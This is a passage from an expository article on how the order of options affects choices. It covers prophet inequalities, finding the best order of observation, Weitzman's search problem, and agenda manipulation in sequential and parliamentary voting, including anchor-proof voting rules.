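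The main difficulty is that the chooser can open each box only once. To set the thresholds, Peng and Tang spread each box's chance of having the largest prize over the course of the search. The thresholds then determine the probability with which each box must arrive at each moment. If Γ is too high, these probabilities add up to more than 1 for some box, and the rule cannot be carried out.

The two simplest ways to spread the chances work only up to Γ = 0.632. Peng and Tang found a better way by considering boxes that are each very unlikely to have the largest prize. They required every such box to follow the thresholds that would be best for many identical boxes, and proved that this works up to about 0.7389. They then adjusted the method using 69 whole numbers and gave a computer-assisted proof that the new version reaches 0.74500001.

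In exchange for this guarantee, the chooser takes nothing about a quarter of the time. She takes a prize with probability exactly Γ, because exactly one prize is the largest.

### Finding the best order

A chooser with a particular set of boxes may want the best order for those boxes, rather than a guarantee for all possible sets. *Prophet inequalities and order selection in optimal stopping problems* (Hill, 1983) proved that she can fix this order in advance. The value of a prize she has refused doesn't change the best way to continue, because she can't go back to it and it tells her nothing about the other boxes.

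Hill also proved that changing the order can at most double her expected payoff. This follows from the guarantee for hostile orders, since in any order she expects at least half of what the prophet expects, and never more than the prophet. The example with two boxes can be made to come as close to doubling as we like.

For any given order, backward induction gives the best stopping rule. The hard part is choosing among the n! orders. Agrawal, Sethuraman and Zhang (2019) proved in *On optimal ordering in the optimal stopping problem* that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is NP-hard even if each box can hold only 0, 1 or one value in between.

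Opening the riskier box first, which worked in the earlier example, can be the wrong choice even with only two boxes. Suppose box A contains 8 or 12 with equal probability, and box B contains 0 or 20 with probability 5% each and otherwise 10. Both are worth 10 on average, but B has the larger variance. If the chooser opens B first, she expects 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5. If she opens A first, takes a 12 and otherwise goes on to B, she expects (12 + 10)/2 = 11. Hill and Hordijk (1985), in *Selection of order of observation in optimal stopping problems*, proved that no formula based on the means, variances and higher moments of the individual prizes can always identify the best order, though they found simple rules for some families of distributions.

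The problem is also easier if each box has only two possible prizes. Agrawal and colleagues found an efficient method for this case and proved that the best order gives the chooser at least 80% of what the prophet expects. Random order can't guarantee this, because it achieves at most about 75% in the example with the safe and risky boxes.

Finding the best order is also easy if the chooser must pay to open each box but can go back to any she has opened. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979. Each box has a value z at which the expected amount by which the prize exceeds z equals the cost of opening the box. The chooser should open the boxes from highest z to lowest and stop when the best prize so far is worth at least the next z. Suppose box A costs 1 to open and contains 10 or nothing with equal probability, while box B costs 0.5 and always contains 7. For A, z is 8,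 because (10 − 8)/2 = 1, and for B it is 6.5. She should open A first, although B is worth more on average, and open B only if A is empty. After costs she expects 7.25, compared with 7 if she opens B first and then A. In Agrawal and colleagues' problem, opening a box is free but a refused prize is lost, which is enough to make the best order hard to find.

### Several choices under other constraints

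The order can matter much more when the chooser can take several options and the constraint is not a matroid. Suppose the owner of a hall can let it for one conference worth 100 or for ten meetings worth 5 each, but not both. The meetings are certain, and the conference has a 50% chance of going ahead. If she finds out about the conference before deciding on the meetings, she expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75. If she has to decide on the meetings first, she expects 50 whether she accepts or refuses them.

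*Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems* (Zhang, November 2026) works out how large this effect can be if the only requirement is that any part of an allowed set is also allowed. It shows how quickly the chooser's best guarantee worsens as the number of options, n, grows. The table gives the factor by which the prophet's total can exceed the chooser's under the best rule, up to a constant multiple.

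| Who sets the order | Prophet's advantage |
|---|---|
| A hostile planner | (log n)²/log log n |
| Chance | log n |
| The chooser | log n/log log n |

When only one option can be picked, choosing the order instead of leaving it to chance improves the best guarantee by only a few percentage points. Under these broader constraints, the difference grows without limit as n increases. Aviad Rubinstein and Singla had explained why random orders are better than hostile ones by the principle that big decisions should come first, and Zhang's results extend that principle to chosen orders. When the order is random, knowing the distributions doesn't change the growth rate, but a chooser who can also set the order can use them to consider the options with the greatest consequences first.

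## Choosing the order for a group of voters

If a single chooser knows all the options in advance, their order doesn't matter to her, because she can wait for her favourite. But the order can affect which option a group gets, even when the group also knows them all in advance.

### A cycle of majorities

Suppose three voters must choose one of three sites for a library. They vote on the sites one at a time and must accept the first to win a majority. If the first two fail, they get the third.

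| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, so every site loses to one of the others.

Suppose the voters know each other's preferences and look ahead, and each always votes for the branch that leads to the result she prefers. If A comes first, we can work backwards:

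- If B is second, the vote on B is a choice between B and C, and B wins.
- If C is second, the vote on C is also a choice between B and C. The voters refuse C and get B.
- Either way, refusing A leads to B. A majority prefers A to B, so A wins.

The same argument works for B and C, so whichever site comes first wins. A planner who knows the preferences can therefore get any site he wants.

Voters 2 and 3 both prefer C to A, but rejecting A wouldn't get them C, because voter 2 would then join voter 1 in choosing B. Voter 3 likes B least, so she votes for A. Voters 2 and 3 would both be better off if voter 2 could make a binding promise to support C.

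### A Condorcet winner is safe if voters look ahead

The planner loses this power if one option is a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other option in a one-on-one comparison. Suppose the number of voters is odd and W is the Condorcet winner.

- When W comes up, refusing it leads to some other option. A majority prefers W to that option, so W wins. If W comes last, it wins automatically.
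- Now take the option just before W. Refusing it leads to W, which a majority prefers, so the voters refuse it. The same argument then applies to the option before that, and so on back to the first.

W therefore wins in every order. Nicholas Miller published a more general version of this result in 1977, according to *Voting with Random Proposers* (2024).

The proof requires simple majority rule. If a committee of three must be unanimous, two members may prefer W to the last option, but the third can still block W by holding out for the last option. The proof also depends on the options, rather than the voters, coming one at a time. *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (2018) shows that when people vote in turn on a single ballot listing all the options, strategic voters can reject a Condorcet winner.

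### When voters don't know what is coming

A Condorcet winner is much less certain to win if the voters are searching, as the committees with quotas do. Suppose three voters see three options one at a time, and two yes votes are enough to accept an option. They know only that each option's value to each voter is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If they refuse the first two options, they must take the third. By backward induction, each voter votes yes to the first option if its value to them is above 0.5625, and to the second if its value is above 0.5.

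Suppose the options turn out to have these values:

| Voter | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

D is the Condorcet winner, since voters 1 and 2 prefer it to E and voters 1 and 3 prefer it to F. But D and E each get two votes if they come first or second, so whichever comes earlier wins. D therefore wins in only three of the six orders. A planner can make E win by putting it before D, but can't make F win with any order.

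Voters can also reject a Condorcet winner because it comes too early. If all three voters value D at 0.55 and the other options at 0.4 and 0.3, they refuse D when it comes first. They then refuse the second option too and end up with the third, which they all like less than D. A lone searcher can make both kinds of mistake, so the mistakes come from not knowing what is ahead rather than from disagreement.

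### Why a group may have no "best so far"

The secretary rule requires the employer to recognize a record. For a group, the natural equivalent is an option that beats every earlier option in a majority vote. But once the three voters have seen A, B and C, none of the sites is a record in this sense, because none beats both of the others. If three voters rank three options at random, this happens in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%.

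The group could keep a current leader and compare each new option only with that leader. This works for a single employer, because a candidate who is better than the best so far is also better than everyone earlier. In the cycle, this method makes the last site the leader in every order, even though a majority prefers a site the group has already dropped.

The couple who wanted an undominated flat didn't have this problem, because unanimous preferences can't form a cycle.

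The secretary rule can still find the Condorcet winner if the full set of options has one. Suppose an agent learns the voters' true preferences as options arrive, refuses the first 37%, and takes the next option that beats all earlier ones by majority. The Condorcet winner always passes this test, but another option may pass first. Among the first k options, at most one beats all the others, so the kth option passes with probability at most 1/k. Other options therefore pass no more often than they would for a single employer, and the agent selects the Condorcet winner with probability at least about 1/e.

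### Voting in parliaments

Members of a parliament usually know which proposals are on the agenda before they vote. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) lists many European parliaments that use the successive procedure, including those of Germany, France and Spain. In this procedure, as in the library example, proposals come up one at a time and the first to win a majority passes. The US Congress and the British, Swedish and Finnish parliaments use the amendment procedure, which compares two proposals at a time and carries the winner forward to the next comparison.

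Much research on these procedures assumes that members vote sincerely. Under the successive procedure, a sincere member supports a proposal only if she prefers it to everything still to come. A Condorcet winner is then certain to win only if it is in one of the last two places. It always gets its turn, because a majority prefers it to each earlier proposal, but it then passes only if a majority of members prefer it to all the remaining proposals at once.

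Suppose three members rank three bills P-Q-R, Q-P-R and R-P-Q. P is the Condorcet winner. If P comes first, only the first member votes for it, and Q then beats R. The third member, who voted against P hoping to get R, ends up with Q, her least favourite. She would have voted for P if she had looked ahead.

Bredereck and colleagues show how a planner can exploit sincere voters by building the agenda from the end. He puts his favourite last, then adds other proposals in front, one at a time, choosing any that lacks a majority who prefer it to everything behind it. To get Q, he can put R in front of it and then P in front of both. He can't get R, because a majority prefers P to R and a majority prefers Q to R.

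The planner also needs to know how people will vote. Suppose he wants site A to win in the cycle. If the voters look ahead, he should put A first. If they vote sincerely, he should start with C, which fails and leaves A to beat B. With sincere voters, putting A first would get it only one vote, and B would then win.

Bredereck and colleagues examined 135 sets of real rankings from a public library of preference data to see how much power planners have in practice. Assuming sincere voting, they counted the losing options that could win under a different order.

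| Number of options | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 15.7% | 0% |
| 5 or more | 8.1% | 3.5% |

With an odd number of sincere voters, the order matters under the amendment procedure only if there is no Condorcet winner. The 0% therefore means that all 108 sets with three or four options had a Condorcet winner. This suggests that cycles are rare in choices among a few options, although the data didn't come from parliaments, where members may form more organized blocs.

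When members vote strategically, the successive procedure is also at least as open to manipulation through the voting order as the amendment procedure. Barberà and Gerber (2017) proved this for any required majority in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*. They also found that a simple majority prevents manipulation under both procedures in the widest range of cases.

Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, considers a procedure that protects a Condorcet winner even if everyone votes sincerely. The first proposal passes if it beats each later one in a separate majority vote. Otherwise the members drop it and test the next one the same way. They drop every proposal that comes before the Condorcet winner, because each one loses to it. The Condorcet winner then passes because it beats every later proposal.

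A parliament can also protect a Condorcet winner by ordering proposals by their content. Suppose three members want to spend 1, 2 and 3 million on a project, and each prefers amounts closer to her ideal. The Condorcet winner is 2 million. If it comes first, it gets one sincere vote and fails. If 1 million comes first, it fails and 2 million then beats 3 million. *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2017) recommends such agendas, which run from the extremes to the middle. When preferences have a single peak, as they do here, these agendas make sincere voting an equilibrium whatever members believe about each other, and a simple majority always selects the Condorcet winner. *Voting with Interdependent Values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2022) shows that procedures which all select the Condorcet winner in such settings can give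 very different results if what one member knows affects how much another values a proposal.

### A chair who can adapt

So far the planner has fixed the order in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. In each round, members choose between her proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the new default.

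In their example, the chair ranks four policies W, X, Y, Z, and the default is Z, her least favourite. The three members rank them Z-W-X-Y, X-Y-Z-W and Y-Z-W-X. With three rounds, the chair proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass even though the members look ahead:

- In the last round, the chair proposes her favourite among the policies that can beat the default. She can move the members from Z to Y, from Y to X, or from X to W.
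- In the second round, the members therefore know that accepting X leads to W and that keeping Y leads to X. A majority prefers W.
- In the first round, accepting Y leads to W. Keeping Z leads to X, because the chair would then have only two rounds left. A majority again prefers W.

All three members prefer Z, the policy they started with, to W. If the chair had to fix her proposals in advance, the best she could get would be X.

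Ali and colleagues proved that such a chair always gets her favourite policy, given enough rounds, if for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition fails if a policy other than her favourite is a Condorcet winner, because no majority prefers any alternative to it.

### A chair who doesn't know the votes

The chair in that example knows everyone's preferences. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, showed that a chair can sometimes do as well without this knowledge. In their model, a hiring committee ranks all the candidates so that it can make an offer to the next one if someone declines. The chair puts pairs of candidates to a majority vote. If the committee has ranked A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C without another vote.

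With three candidates, the chair should first hold a vote between the two she likes less, and then one between the winner and her favourite. If her favourite loses, she should also hold a vote between her favourite and the loser of the first vote.

Suppose the majorities form the same cycle as before and the chair's favourite is A. B beats C in the first vote, and A then beats B. The final ranking is A, B, C, and the committee never votes on A against C, a vote A would have lost. If the chair had put A against C second, the ranking would have been B, C, A. Her method works for any cycle of three, because the candidate who could beat her favourite always loses the first vote.

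For longer lists, the chair adds candidates one at a time, from her least favourite to her favourite. She puts each new candidate to a vote against the highest-ranked one so far, then the next, until the new candidate wins a vote or reaches the bottom. Curello and Sinander call this method regret-free because even if she had known every vote in advance, no other agenda would have given her a ranking clearly closer to her own. If the majorities contain no cycle, every agenda gives the same ranking, so the chair has no influence.

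These results assume that each pair would get the same votes whenever it came up. Curello and Sinander justify this by showing that no other way of voting is clearly better for a member than sincere voting, whatever the others do.

### Ballots that depend on the order

The order can matter even if the group votes only once, after everyone has seen all the options. When residents look through a list of local projects on a website and tick those they approve, for example, an excellent project can make the next one look worse. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, cite evidence of this effect from job interviews, in which assessors rated a candidate lower if the other candidates they had seen were better.

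In this model, a planner decides the order in which each voter sees the options, and the order can differ between voters. Each voter has a fixed ranking of the options and finds some of them acceptable. She approves an option if it is acceptable and better than everything she has already seen, and she can't change her mind later. In secretary-problem terms, she approves every acceptable record.

Suppose five voters find both a park and a pool acceptable. Two prefer the park and three prefer the pool. If each voter sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and the pool wins 3 to 2. If everyone sees the park first, all five approve it, and the three who prefer the pool then approve that too, so the park wins 5 to 3.

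A voting rule is anchor-proof if the planner can never change the result by changing the order. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou proved that with approval ballots, the only anchor-proof rules are those that ignore the ballots and always give the same result. The proof has three steps:

1. If a rule doesn't always give the same result, two sets of ballots must lead to different results. Changing one set into the other, one voter at a time, must change the result at some point. At that point, a single voter changes the result by switching from ballot S to ballot T.
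2. If S and T have no option in common, consider the ballot that approves everything in either of them. Its result must differ from that of S or that of T, and it shares options with both. So there are always two overlapping ballots with different results.
3. Suppose the voter's favourite is in the overlap and she finds everything acceptable. The planner can get either ballot from her by showing her the options on it from worst to best, and then all the others. She approves nothing after her favourite. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but the result is different.

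One biased voter is therefore enough to make a rule vulnerable, but only when that voter's ballot can change the result. Under ordinary approval voting, an option wins in every order if more voters rank it first than accept any single alternative. For example, if 60 of 100 voters rank the park first and no other project is acceptable to more than 50, the park wins regardless of the order.

A planner who knows nothing about the voters can't be sure of benefiting from choosing the order. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou show that for approval voting and many similar rules, whichever order he picks, another would be better for him in at least one possible case. This protection is limited, because he can still gamble by showing his favourite first, when everyone who finds it acceptable will approve it. Knowing only how many voters accept each option can remove the risk. For example, if his favourite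 is the only option acceptable to everyone, showing it first guarantees that it wins.

Giving each voter an independent random order would treat the options equally. A voter approves her rth choice only if she sees it before all r − 1 better ones, which has probability 1/r. If she finds every option acceptable, her favourite gets one vote, her second choice half a vote on average, and her third choice a third. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou object that random orders may seem less transparent, and that a fair procedure may need to be robust every time, not only on average.

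Ranked ballots offer a better defence. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), Fioravanti and Terzopoulou assume that voters notice the same options as before but also rank them. A rule is then anchor-proof exactly when it uses only the first choice on each ballot. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, is the best-known example.

A voter always includes her favourite and puts it first, so the order can't affect a rule that uses only first choices. No other rule is anchor-proof. Suppose two sets of ballots have the same first choices. Each set could come from some group of voters. If the planner showed every voter her favourite first, each ballot would shrink to that favourite, and the two sets would become identical. Under an anchor-proof rule, this change can't alter either result, so the rule must give the same result for both original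 sets.

A rule that ignores everything below the first choice can select a project even when a majority prefers another. Suppose four voters rank three projects A-C-B, three rank them B-C-A, and two rank them C-A-B. Plurality voting selects A, but C is the Condorcet winner, since five of the nine voters prefer it to A and six prefer it to B. If the first four voters instead ranked the projects A-B-C and the next three ranked them B-A-C, the first choices would be the same, but A would be the Condorcet winner. A rule that uses only first choices must give the same result in both cases, so no anchor-proof rule can always select the Condorcet winner.
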